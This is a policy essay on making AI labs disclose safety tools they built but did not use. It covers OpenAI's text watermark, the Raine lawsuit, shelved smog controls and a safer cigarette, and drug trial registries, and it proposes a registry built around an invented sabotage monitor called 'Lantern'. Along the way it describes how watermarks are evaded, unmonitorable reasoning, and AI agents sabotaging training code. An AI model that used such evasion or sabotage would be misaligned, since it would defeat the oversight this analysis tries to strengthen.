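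Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* why partial access is a poor substitute for open research. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR had to show in advance how each question was connected to the risk of misaligned models. It couldn't simply ask a lab to describe its training process in detail, though the answer might have raised concerns nobody had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. If all the research were open, outsiders wouldn't need to guess what would matter.

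The plan would also remove much of the incentive to race. Many researchers think it helps safety when models write out their reasoning in words that people can monitor. But labs have a reason to work on models that reason in a form people can't read, in case a rival gets there first. If all research is open, a lab that builds such a model gives up its ability to monitor it, and competitors immediately get any improvement. The AI Futures Project contrasts this with "filtered transparency", in which auditors inside the data centres approve partly redacted reports. Under that system, a lab could still profit from a model with unreadable reasoning, so it would have a reason to persuade the auditors that the model was less dangerous than it sounded.

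Openness helps anyone who wants to build AI in secret. The AI Futures Project estimates very roughly that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, compared with 47% under filtered transparency. If researchers could not leave the data centre or send anything out, the figure would be about 14%. These estimates deserve little weight because the people who made them say they are not security experts. But if they are roughly right, filtered transparency would still leak nearly half of the secrets, mostly because researchers would remember them when they went home. The AI Futures Project worries more about governments regulating AI badly than about secret projects, so it prefers total transparency.

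Publishing everything makes sense only with an agreement between the United States and China. If American labs did it alone, Chinese labs could use their work and publish nothing in return. Under the deal, monitors from both governments would make sure each company recorded its work, and each country could check how the other was using its computing power. The deal would also limit how fast labs improved their algorithms. That limit is the plan's main protection against leaks, since a secret project can't copy an algorithm that nobody has invented. Publication without the limit would help every follower move faster, but the AI Futures Project is happy for other companies and countries to catch up if the limit is in place, because it would be harder for one company or government to dominate the rest.

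This plan would help more with shelved safety tools than any of the others. A monitor's code and test results would be open to everyone, even if the lab had never used it. Someone would still have to find them in an enormous collection of records, but could ask an AI to search and write a short report. Other labs could then try the monitor on their own models. Attackers could also study the code, including that of safeguards already in use.

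The AI Futures Project concedes that labs unable to hide their test results might put on "safety theater" by avoiding tests that could embarrass them. It also expects opposition from the leading labs and much of the US executive branch. Cotra agrees that the plan asks a great deal, since it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and make the United States give up a large part of its lead over China. Cotra therefore expects a more limited system in practice that relies heavily on outside auditors.

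## Safety tools that were built and not used

OpenAI spent about two years debating whether to switch on a text watermark, a tool that marks ChatGPT's writing so that software can recognise it. This is the best-documented case of an AI lab building a safety tool and leaving it off. The records are fuller for two older products, smog controls for cars and a cigarette meant to cause less cancer, because prosecutors and trial lawyers could make the companies hand over documents and answer questions.

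### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The watermark replaces the random pick with one that only looks random. A secret key and the last few tokens together determine a number between 0 and 1 for every possible next token, and nobody without the key can tell these numbers from random ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson developed the idea while working at OpenAI and described it in late 2022, in a talk posted as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*.

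If a token has probability *p* and its secret number is *r*, the model picks the token with the largest *r*^(1/*p*). Averaged over all possible keys, the model picks each token with exactly probability *p*, so the quality of the writing shouldn't suffer. But the picked tokens tend to have high secret numbers. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a detector uses this by recomputing *r* for each token in a passage and adding up the values of −ln(1 − *r*). A token that someone chose without the key adds 1 on average. A watermarked token adds 1.5 on average if the model was choosing between two equally likely words.

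If every token in a 100-token passage were an even choice of that kind, the passage would score about 150 with the watermark and about 100 without it, give or take 10, so there would be little doubt about which it was. The watermark is harder to detect in real text because many tokens are nearly forced, like "America" after "the United States of", and a forced token carries no signal. If only a fifth of the tokens were even choices and the rest were forced, the marked passage would score about 110, which unmarked text often reaches by chance. At 1,600 tokens, the same mixture would score about 160 points above unmarked text, with normal variation of only 40.

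OpenAI had a working watermarking prototype by the time of the lecture. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* reproduces a passage in which Aaronson credits the prototype to the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner and says that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal.

### What OpenAI knew about it

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year and that one person said releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button" (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*). Its reporters had seen internal documents and talked to people familiar with the work. The Decoder (2024) reports an internal estimate that the method was 99.9% effective on a long enough text.

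OpenAI had also studied how people would react. *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes the Journal's account of the results. A worldwide survey in April 2023 found four-to-one support for a tool to detect AI writing. But in a separate survey of ChatGPT users that month, 69% expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

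The 99.9% figure is hard to interpret without details of the tests that produced it. It could mean that the detector caught 999 of every 1,000 marked texts, which would leave the rate of false accusations unknown. Or it could mean that the detector wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 unmarked texts, in which case a university that checked 100,000 honest essays would accuse about 100 innocent students.

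On the day the Journal's story appeared, OpenAI confirmed in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that the watermark existed. The method held up well against local changes such as paraphrasing, but people could defeat it by translating the text, having another AI model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between words and then deleting it. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for people whose first language isn't English, and that even a low error rate would produce many false positives across a huge amount of text. It had prioritised marks for images and sound, which it considered riskier than text. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Hesitant to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool* mentions another concern that someone could work out the technique if OpenAI gave the detector to too many people.

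These are real drawbacks, but they don't fully explain the decision. A tool that a determined cheat can beat may still catch the many students who paste in an answer unchanged. A school's rules could address the worry about non-native writers, which concerns how teachers would treat honest use of AI. OpenAI's update also left out the survey of its users. Willison considers that commercial problem central because, when several companies sell good models, a company that is alone in marking its text loses customers to the others and doesn't stop cheating. The Decoder adds that OpenAI wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation, because without one it risked its "credibility as responsible actors".

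The watermark was partly known before the leak. Aaronson had talked about the prototype in public, and OpenAI (2024) had said in a March case study that it hired a researcher to work on text watermarks in 2022 and commissioned a poll of 18,000 people in 2023. The leak revealed how well the tool worked, how long it had been ready and how many customers OpenAI might lose by using it.

### What changed when the law required marking

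The EU's AI Act now requires AI companies to mark generated text, so a company that marks its text in Europe no longer has to fear that its rivals won't do the same. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 and exempts very short text, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright* notes that companies have a transition period. Anthropic chose a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark and, according to InfoQ (2026), applies it on Claude's website, in its coding tool and through cloud partners. Google had published its method for text in October 2024, according to Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025).

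OpenAI watermarked images and audio first. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company added the SynthID watermark in May to images that already carried signed information about their origin, and opened a public tool for checking them. It extended both to audio in July. On 5 October it announced a text watermark in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, more than three years after its earlier one was reportedly ready.

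*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes OpenAI's new watermarking method, textGrain. OpenAI would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks, and business customers anywhere could turn on the watermark for text they generated through the API. Outside the EU, it would stay off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations could apply to use the detector, which OpenAI did not make public because of the risk of errors. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was much less reliable for mathematics, which leaves less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

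OpenAI marks text by default only in the EU, where its rivals have to do the same. This fits the commercial explanation for the earlier delay but doesn't prove it. Any company would have to comply with the law, and OpenAI still describes text watermarking as an early technology with serious limits.

Within weeks of OpenAI publishing a technical report, outside researchers Dao and colleagues rebuilt the detector from it and tested it with 1,000 different keys. The average false positive rate stayed near the advertised 1%, but some keys had much higher rates. A company uses one key for everything, so its own rate could be far above the average. If nine keys in ten never flagged human writing and the tenth flagged 10% of it, the average would still be 1%. Dao and colleagues also found that SynthID's detector exceeded its advertised rate on computer code with every key they tried. They propose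 a stricter threshold for textGrain, which would miss some more AI text.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, compared textGrain with the type of watermark Aaronson had designed. Their results are about very long texts and ignore constant factors, so they give only a rough guide. In a 10,000-token text where the model is about 90% sure of each token, Aaronson's type could remain detectable with about 3% of the marked tokens left, while textGrain would need about 10%. In return, textGrain keeps more variety in the model's answers. They also constructed a simple example of a watermark that kept variety without the same loss of detectability. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done this work while the company kept the method secret.

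California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, wouldn't have forced OpenAI to use its text watermark, because the law doesn't cover text. It requires companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool to detect them. Legislators delayed the law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. A broader marking bill, AB 3211, failed in 2024.

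### A detector without an intervention

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that the company's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone. The Raines argue that OpenAI could have intervened, since ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text.

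OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November. It argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before using ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible is still an open question. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families in San Francisco who were still finding out. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated cases. The Raines' account of the flags remains an allegation.

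Even if accurate, it doesn't settle what OpenAI should have done. Cutting off a person in distress could do harm, and alerting someone else risks invading the person's privacy or raising a false alarm. But a rule that only required labs to list their unused tools would miss this case, because the detector was in use. The rule would also have to make labs disclose what they do when a detector finds something.

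### Smog controls and a safer cigarette

In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Its complaint in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* alleged that the companies had conspired since 1953 not to compete over pollution controls. They had shared patents free of charge since 1955 and, according to the complaint, had agreed that none of them would fit new equipment before the others. For the 1962 model year, for example, they could have fitted cars nationwide with a device that stops fumes escaping from the crankcase, but they allegedly agreed to wait until 1963.

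The complaint also alleged that in 1964 the carmakers agreed to tell California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from other manufacturers, and the carmakers fitted their own controls to 1966 models. Pollution controls cost money and did little to sell cars, so no company wanted to pay for them alone, and none had to as long as they all waited.

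Local officials in Los Angeles had pressed the carmakers about smog for years, but most of the evidence came from a federal grand jury investigation. The companies settled in 1969 without a trial or any admission of guilt. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and made them license the shared patents to others without royalties. It also kept much of the evidence out of public view. Because no court had heard testimony, people suing for damages couldn't use the judgment as ready-made evidence of a conspiracy. In 1971, Representative Phillip Burton placed an internal Justice Department memorandum on the case in the Congressional Record.

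The cigarette maker Liggett acted alone. Its researchers spent years on a project called XA, which added palladium and a nitrate to tobacco. When they painted tar from the treated cigarettes on the skin of mice, it caused far fewer tumours than ordinary tar. Liggett had a product close to market by the end of the 1970s but never sold it.

In 1988 the public learned what had happened inside Liggett, when James Mold, who had helped run the company's research, testified in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, a lawsuit brought by a smoker's family. Mold said the company's lawyers feared that selling a safer cigarette would amount to admitting that the others were dangerous. Lawyers had begun to attend project meetings and collect the notes. Mold also recalled the company's president saying that Philip Morris, a much larger rival, had threatened to retaliate, though this evidence is second-hand. Liggett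 argued that results in mice did not show that the cigarette would be safer for people. That was true, but the company never sold the cigarette or published evidence that might have settled the question.

### Could outsiders have asked for these tools?

People can't demand a tool they don't know exists. The carmakers are the best example. California had the power to require exhaust controls but depended on the industry to say what was feasible, and the industry changed its estimate only when other firms produced working devices. Similarly, smokers couldn't ask Liggett why it wasn't selling the safer cigarette it had developed, even though they could ask for safer cigarettes in general.

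The argument is weaker for watermarks, because academic researchers and Google published their own methods, and European legislators required AI-generated content to be marked without seeing OpenAI's test results. For some other AI safety tools, outsiders are in a position more like California's in 1964. Only a lab can test a monitor on its unreleased models, so if the lab says that no monitor works well enough yet, no other supplier can easily prove it wrong.

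Disclosing a tool also doesn't ensure that a lab will use it. OpenAI's watermark was publicly known after August 2024, but the company didn't switch it on for another two years. The people who wanted it couldn't make OpenAI use it, and customers who disliked it could move to another chatbot. Disclosure would have more effect where a regulator can act on it or a rival can copy the tool.

### When an unused tool becomes evidence

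A company that reports an unused safety tool gives useful evidence to anyone it later harms. American courts often judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Suppose a monitor would cost a lab $2 million a year, and the lab estimates from its tests that the monitor would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The monitor would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, so leaving it off looks negligent. Without the test results, an injured person would have to guess at both probabilities.

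A lab couldn't rely on the defence that no other lab used such a monitor either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios that could have received the weather forecast, even though most tugs at the time didn't carry them. In many product cases, injured people have to show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design, and a finished tool would be very strong evidence of that.

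To win the case, the injured person would have to show not only that the tool existed but that it would have prevented the particular harm. In *Cipollone*, the jury awarded $400,000 over Liggett's advertising and failure to warn before 1966, not over the cigarette it never sold, and an appeals court later overturned the award. A watermark would usually be even weaker evidence, because student cheating rarely causes an injury that anyone could sue over.

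Lawsuits can also uncover unused tools without a disclosure law, as happened with Mold's testimony. With a disclosure duty, a regulator might hear about an unused monitor before anyone was hurt, and people who would otherwise never have suspected it existed could sue.

### Would liability stop labs building safety tools?

If building a safety tool creates a legal risk, the easiest way to avoid that risk is not to build the tool. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence addresses a similar problem. Under the rule, an injured person generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. The rule doesn't protect a company that had a safety tool before the accident and left it unused.

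Liggett's history suggests that fear of lawsuits can do damage even after the research is under way. The company worked on XA for years, but if Mold's account is right, fear of liability stopped it from selling the result and changed who kept the notes. A lab in the same position might still build monitors but let its lawyers decide which tests to run and what to write down. That would weaken a disclosure law nearly as much as building no monitors, because the lab would have fewer results to report.

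Labs have reasons to keep building safety tools. They need some control over the models that write the labs' code, and a court could also hold the lack of a monitor against them if a competent lab would have had one. The incentive is weakest for tools that protect only people outside the lab and put off customers, such as watermarks.

A legislature could reduce the risk by barring people from using a lab's report as evidence of negligence. If injured people could still demand the underlying test records, the lab would get little protection, since their lawyers would learn from the report what to ask for. If they couldn't, a lab could keep its worst records out of court just by reporting them. A possible compromise is to protect only the report, and only if the lab files it accurately and on time. Lawyers would still learn of the tool, but the lab would no longer have to fear that a jury would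 treat the report as an admission of negligence.

### Three possible duties

A law could require a lab to disclose that an unused tool exists, how it performed in tests, or why the lab isn't using it.

| Duty | What it would have added about OpenAI's watermark before August 2024 | Effect on liability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose existence | Very little, except that the tool was ready to use | Tells injured people what to ask for | Doesn't show whether the tool is any good |
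| Disclose test results | The tests behind the 99.9% figure, including false positives and results after rewording | Supplies evidence about what the tool could have prevented | The lab chooses the tests |
| Explain non-use | OpenAI's concerns about evasion and non-native writers, and perhaps about losing customers | Puts the lab's reasons on record | The lab can leave out an embarrassing reason |

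Requiring labs to disclose only that a tool exists would be the least burdensome option, and it would have helped most in the carmakers' case, where California believed that the equipment wasn't ready. The requirement needs a threshold, because a lab drops many rough ideas for every tool that works. The law could limit the requirement to tools that staff had tested on a model in use inside or outside the company. Even then, learning that a lab has a monitor it doesn't use would give a regulator little more than a reason to ask questions.

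Test results are much more useful. With them, a teacher could judge whether to trust a detector, another lab could decide whether to copy a monitor, and a regulator could weigh the harm a tool prevents against its drawbacks. The work on textGrain shows how quickly outsiders can improve on a company's own account once they have something to examine. A duty to report results would probably be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a duty to give opinions, and a lab could still withhold details that would weaken a safeguard if disclosed.

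An explanation is useful because the same results can justify different decisions. A monitor that slows every task by a fifth might be a poor choice for a chatbot and an obvious one for an AI agent that can change a model's training code. But Liggett could have answered truthfully that the mouse tests proved nothing about people, and OpenAI's public explanation in 2024 was accurate but incomplete. Even with the test results, readers would need internal records, such as the survey of ChatGPT's users, to discover a commercial reason. Requiring a public explanation would also encourage a lab's lawyers to draft something bland. A regulator who could ask follow-up questions in private would probably learn more.

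Test results should therefore take priority among the three, with a short explanation. A lab under this duty would still benefit from running only easy tests, or from reporting only the ones that went well, unless it had to register each test before it knew the result.

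## What drug trial registries show about buried results

Since the 2000s, drug companies have had to list many of their trials in a public registry before anyone knows the results, so outsiders can notice when a result never appears. Journals and legislators introduced these rules because companies and researchers tended to publish their successes and keep quiet about their failures.

### The missing antidepressant trials

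The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this habit the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes his worst case, in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in researchers' filing cabinets. A useless treatment would then appear to have solid evidence behind it. Withholding results can also conceal harm. In 2004 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over trial results showing that its antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) says the company had suppressed those results.

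Outsiders usually find it hard to measure how many trial results are missing because they don't have the full set. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) avoids this problem by using the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can go on sale. A company must tell the FDA in advance about every trial it intends to use in an application and how it will analyse the data, and must later hand over the raw data. The researchers collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for a journal article on each.

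| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgement | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Eleven of the articles were misleading. The main result that the company had specified in advance was not significant, so they highlighted a better one, and nine of them left out the disappointing result altogether. The average benefit over a placebo, measured against how much patients' scores normally vary, was 0.41 in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the articles exaggerated it by about a third. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether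 companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had turned them down.

Some of the missing trials had appeared in print, but a company can publish a trial dozens of times and still bury its main result. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of 74 antidepressant trials from the FDA's files, found that 32 had no article of their own, but 23 of these appeared in articles that combined several trials. Only 12% of the combined articles examined the original question of whether the drug beat a placebo. One trial of the drug duloxetine appeared in 44 such articles and another in 36.

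The FDA had the results of all 74 trials while doctors were relying on the journals. Some of the FDA's reviews were on its website, but for the eight older drugs the researchers needed paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. If AI labs report only in confidence, a regulator could likewise make decisions on complete evidence while everyone else works from a distorted version.

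### What sponsors must enter, and when

Congress created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov through a 1997 law, and it opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 a group of leading medical journal editors announced that they would publish only registered trials. From 2005, as *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains, their journals required researchers to register a trial before the first patient joined. The editors had no legal power, but researchers wanted to publish in their journals, and registrations rose by 73% in five months that year.

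A registry entry gives the trial's purpose, design and locations, who can take part, whether it is still recruiting, and its primary and secondary outcomes. The primary outcome is the main measure the researchers will use to judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year. Naming it in advance makes it easier to catch researchers who later switch to a more flattering measure, as in the 11 misleading articles.

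The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) made registration mandatory for many trials, and its section 801 and later rules required sponsors to post results. The sponsor, which is the company, university or other body that starts and controls the trial, must do so within one year of the "primary completion date", when the last patient has the final check for the primary outcome. The law covers many trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices, but not the earliest trials in people (phase 1) or small feasibility studies of devices. By July 2024 ClinicalTrials.gov had more than 500,000 studies, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the law did not cover most of them.

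Sponsors disagreed about which trials the law covered until the government issued a detailed rule in 2016. The first results under that rule were due in January 2018, more than ten years after Congress passed the law.

Sponsors can also apply for a certificate that lets them post results later if the FDA has not yet approved the product or the new use they are testing, or in exceptional circumstances. In September 2019, 666 trials that would otherwise have been due had a certificate, about 14% of the total. An unapproved drug is the closest match in medicine for an unreleased AI model. If legislators copied this exemption into an AI law, labs could delay reporting on the models that outsiders know least about.

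### Did registration bring out the failures?

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

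Registration would explain the drop if researchers used to measure many outcomes and present the best one as the main result. Some evidence supports this. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome, so nearly half might have looked successful if the researchers could have chosen their primary outcome after seeing the results.

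Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the drop. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), which is evidence against a shift toward comparing treatments with effective drugs. Some industry support was present in 23 of the 25 later trials, so reduced company involvement is also an unlikely cause. Hiding failures would make the published results look better, so it can't explain the drop either. Drug development may have produced fewer good candidates, though nearly all the trials tested treatments that the FDA had already approved.

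Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less room for new treatments to help. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, and it may have picked treatments whose value was more uncertain. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the change. Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials on their list were first funded before ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Many of these probably registered partway through. Registering late could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it is a weaker safeguard than naming the outcome before the trial begins.

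A follow-up to the antidepressant study gives better evidence, because it again compares journal articles with the FDA's files. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported 11% of the negative trials of the older drugs, compared with 47% (seven of 15) for the newer ones. They also exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit half as much, by 0.05 rather than 0.10.

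Of the eight negative trials that journals did not report accurately, two appeared only in a combined article with a positive conclusion, and six never appeared. The paper's list of trials gives no registry number for any of those six, while all 22 trials with a registry number appeared in a journal in some form. This fits the idea that registered trials are harder to bury, although the unregistered trials may just be older ones, from before the rules were strict. The researchers think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have caused much of it anyway.

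### How many sponsors obey

Sponsors have often ignored the duty to post results. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked all the trials it could identify whose results were due by September 2019. Of these 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9%) had results posted on time and 2,686 (63.8%) had results posted at all, which left 1,523 without posted results.

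Commercial secrecy can't be the whole reason for late reporting, because companies reported on time more often than universities and hospitals did. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with only 31.4% reported on time. Sponsors that ran many trials did far better than those that ran few, probably because they had staff and procedures for reporting. That is mildly encouraging for AI, where a duty to disclose would fall on a few large companies. However, once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported.

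In an April 2026 statement, the FDA said that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry, compared with 36% in the 2019 data. But the two analyses selected trials differently, and the FDA's figure doesn't show how many sponsors were on time. On 30 March, the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily.

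Formal enforcement is rare. As of July 2026, the FDA's ClinicalTrials.gov enforcement table listed eight notices of noncompliance, the earliest from 2021, and no fines. The agency sent two more notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The campaign group UAEM reviewed the first five notices and found that they were usually effective.

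Europe has a similar problem. Pkhakadze (2026) reported in *Key Finding* in November that sponsors there post only 48% of results by the legal deadline, and that the European Medicines Agency is taking new enforcement measures.

Overdue results often do come out. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials with primary completion dates between 2014 and 2017. Researchers registered 64% of them in advance and posted results on the registry for 46%, but they reported results for 81% somewhere within five years, often in a journal article.

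Even when compliance is poor, a registry lets outsiders see which results are missing. DeVito and colleagues could count 1,523 unreported trials only because each one was in the registry. They also set up a public website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor, but nobody can make such a list for AI safety tools.

### Why readers need the failures too

Suppose a lab tests 20 safety techniques that are all useless, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. The chance that all 20 tests correctly find nothing is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one useless technique looks effective is about 64%. If one does and the lab publishes only that result, readers see a technique that passed a respectable test and don't know that 19 others failed.

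Readers who knew about all 20 tests could ask for stronger evidence, for example by accepting a technique only if its result would occur by luck in at most 0.25% of tests (5% divided by 20). There is a 4.9% chance that any of the 20 useless techniques would meet that standard. Repeating the test on the apparent winner gives the same protection, because a useless technique passes two separate tests only 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%).

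The problem gets worse if the lab can also choose what to measure. With five separate measures for each technique, the lab has 100 chances of a lucky result, and the probability of at least one rises to 99.4%. Real measures often overlap, so the true probability would be lower, but the lab would still have many chances to find a good result to report.

Suppose a lab tests 100 techniques, ten of which work. Each test passes an effective technique 80% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time, so on average eight effective techniques and 4.5 useless ones pass. If the lab publishes only its successes, more than a third of them (4.5 out of 12.5) are false, and two effective techniques go unreported along with the failures.

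An AI lab may also want a test to fail, which would be unusual for a drug company testing its own product. If a monitor is expensive or annoys customers, a bad result gives the lab a respectable reason not to use it. A good monitor that would pass any one test 80% of the time would still have a 49% chance of failing at least one of three separate tests (1 − 0.8^3), and the lab could cite that failure. Publishing only failures would mislead readers as much as publishing only successes, so a registry has to include every serious test, whatever the result.

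### A registry entry for a safety technique

A proposal for AI registries already exists, but it covers models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a list of the most capable models, based partly on the FDA's lists of drugs, devices and trials. Developers would register each model before public deployment, describing its size, computing power, training data, general design, security and test results, and would check the entry twice a year. Governments would keep the registry confidential where necessary, fine developers a percentage of their turnover for not complying, and require other companies to use only registered models.

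That design would do little about the gaps in the current rules. A model that never left the lab would not need an entry, and it would have no outside users who could refuse to use it because it was unregistered. A shelved safety tool would appear only if the lab happened to mention it in a model's test results.

A registry of safety techniques would need a different form. The table shows one possible version, filled in for Lantern, a fictional monitor that checks code written by a lab's AI agents.

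| Field | When the lab fills it in | Invented entry for Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Before the test | Detect sabotage in changes that AI agents make to training code |
| Model | Before the test | The lab's strongest internal model, in the version that staff are using on 1 March |
| Planned test | Before the test | 200 changes with planted sabotage and 1,000 harmless ones. Lantern passes if it catches at least 80% of the sabotage and flags no more than 2% of the harmless changes |
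| Result | Within 30 days of the test | Caught 172 of 200 (86%); flagged 12 of 1,000 harmless changes (1.2%); made tasks take 18% longer |
| Status | With the result, and whenever it changes | Not in use |
| Reason for non-use | With the status | Too many false alarms; slows down research |

The planned test matters most because it puts the pass mark on record before the result is known. Without a pass mark, the lab could have looked at the 86%, then decided it needed 90% and called Lantern a failure. Instead, it has to explain why it isn't using a tool that passed. If it had abandoned the test halfway, the entry would show an overdue result, as ClinicalTrials.gov does for an unreported trial.

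Readers could also check the lab's reasons. Suppose its agents make 50,000 harmless code changes a week. At a false alarm rate of 1.2%, Lantern would raise 600 false alarms. If each takes an engineer ten minutes, that is 100 hours of work a week, or two to three full-time jobs. For a large lab, this is a small amount of work for catching most attempts at sabotage, so the complaint about false alarms looks weak. The 18% delay is a more serious objection, so a regulator might ask whether the lab could use Lantern only on the most sensitive code.

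The lab's entry could omit Lantern's instructions, its code and the 28 acts of sabotage it missed, to avoid weakening the monitor. But the entry would have to describe the planned test precisely, because a plan to "assess whether the monitor is useful" would let the lab reach any conclusion it liked.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug trial is a separate project that begins when the first patient joins, but work on a monitor is more continuous. Engineers might revise and test one 50 times in a week. If they had to register every test, they would spend more time on forms than on safety, and readers couldn't find the important tests among the rest. A more practical rule would require labs to register a test when they will use the result to help decide whether to deploy a tool, or when they plan to cite it in a system card or risk report.

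A lab could easily get round a rule that it must register tests before running them. Repeating a trial with 150 patients takes a lot of time and money, but a lab can often repeat a test of a monitor in an afternoon. It could run the test privately, then register a "planned" test with a pass mark chosen to give the answer it wanted, so the date on the entry would be very weak evidence that the plan came first. An outside evaluator could make this harder by supplying new test cases after the lab had registered its plan, since the lab could not have tried those beforehand.

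Labs also have less to gain from registering. A drug company gives the FDA its plans and raw data because it wants permission to sell a drug, and researchers register trials because they want to publish. A lab can use a model internally without a licence or a journal publication. Regulators and evaluators could copy the journal editors by refusing to count an unregistered test as evidence that a model is safe. Labs would then register the tests they want credit for, but only a legal duty would cover a monitor they would rather keep secret.

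Drug trials are also hard to run in secret because they involve patients, doctors and hospitals, whereas two engineers can test a monitor without anyone else in the company knowing. The moral case for publication is also stronger when there are patients, who accept risks partly so that others can learn from the results. DeVito and colleagues regard a failure to report as a breach of the researchers' obligations to them. Tests of monitors usually have no human participants, so the argument for publishing the results has to rest on the interests of people the model might harm.

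A one-year deadline would be far too long for AI, because by the time a lab had to report on Lantern, it would probably have replaced the model used in the test. A monitor that caught 86% of one model's sabotage might catch much less from a more capable successor. The 30 days in the example would leave time to check the figures while the result was still relevant. The lab would also need to register a new test when it moved to a much stronger model, or the old entry would soon mislead readers about how well the monitor worked.

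## What software vulnerability disclosure shows about timing and danger

Publishing a software flaw can help attackers as well as the people who need to protect themselves, whereas publishing drug trial results rarely helps anyone do harm. Security researchers have argued for decades about how long to wait before publishing. Most now use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately and publish after a fixed time.

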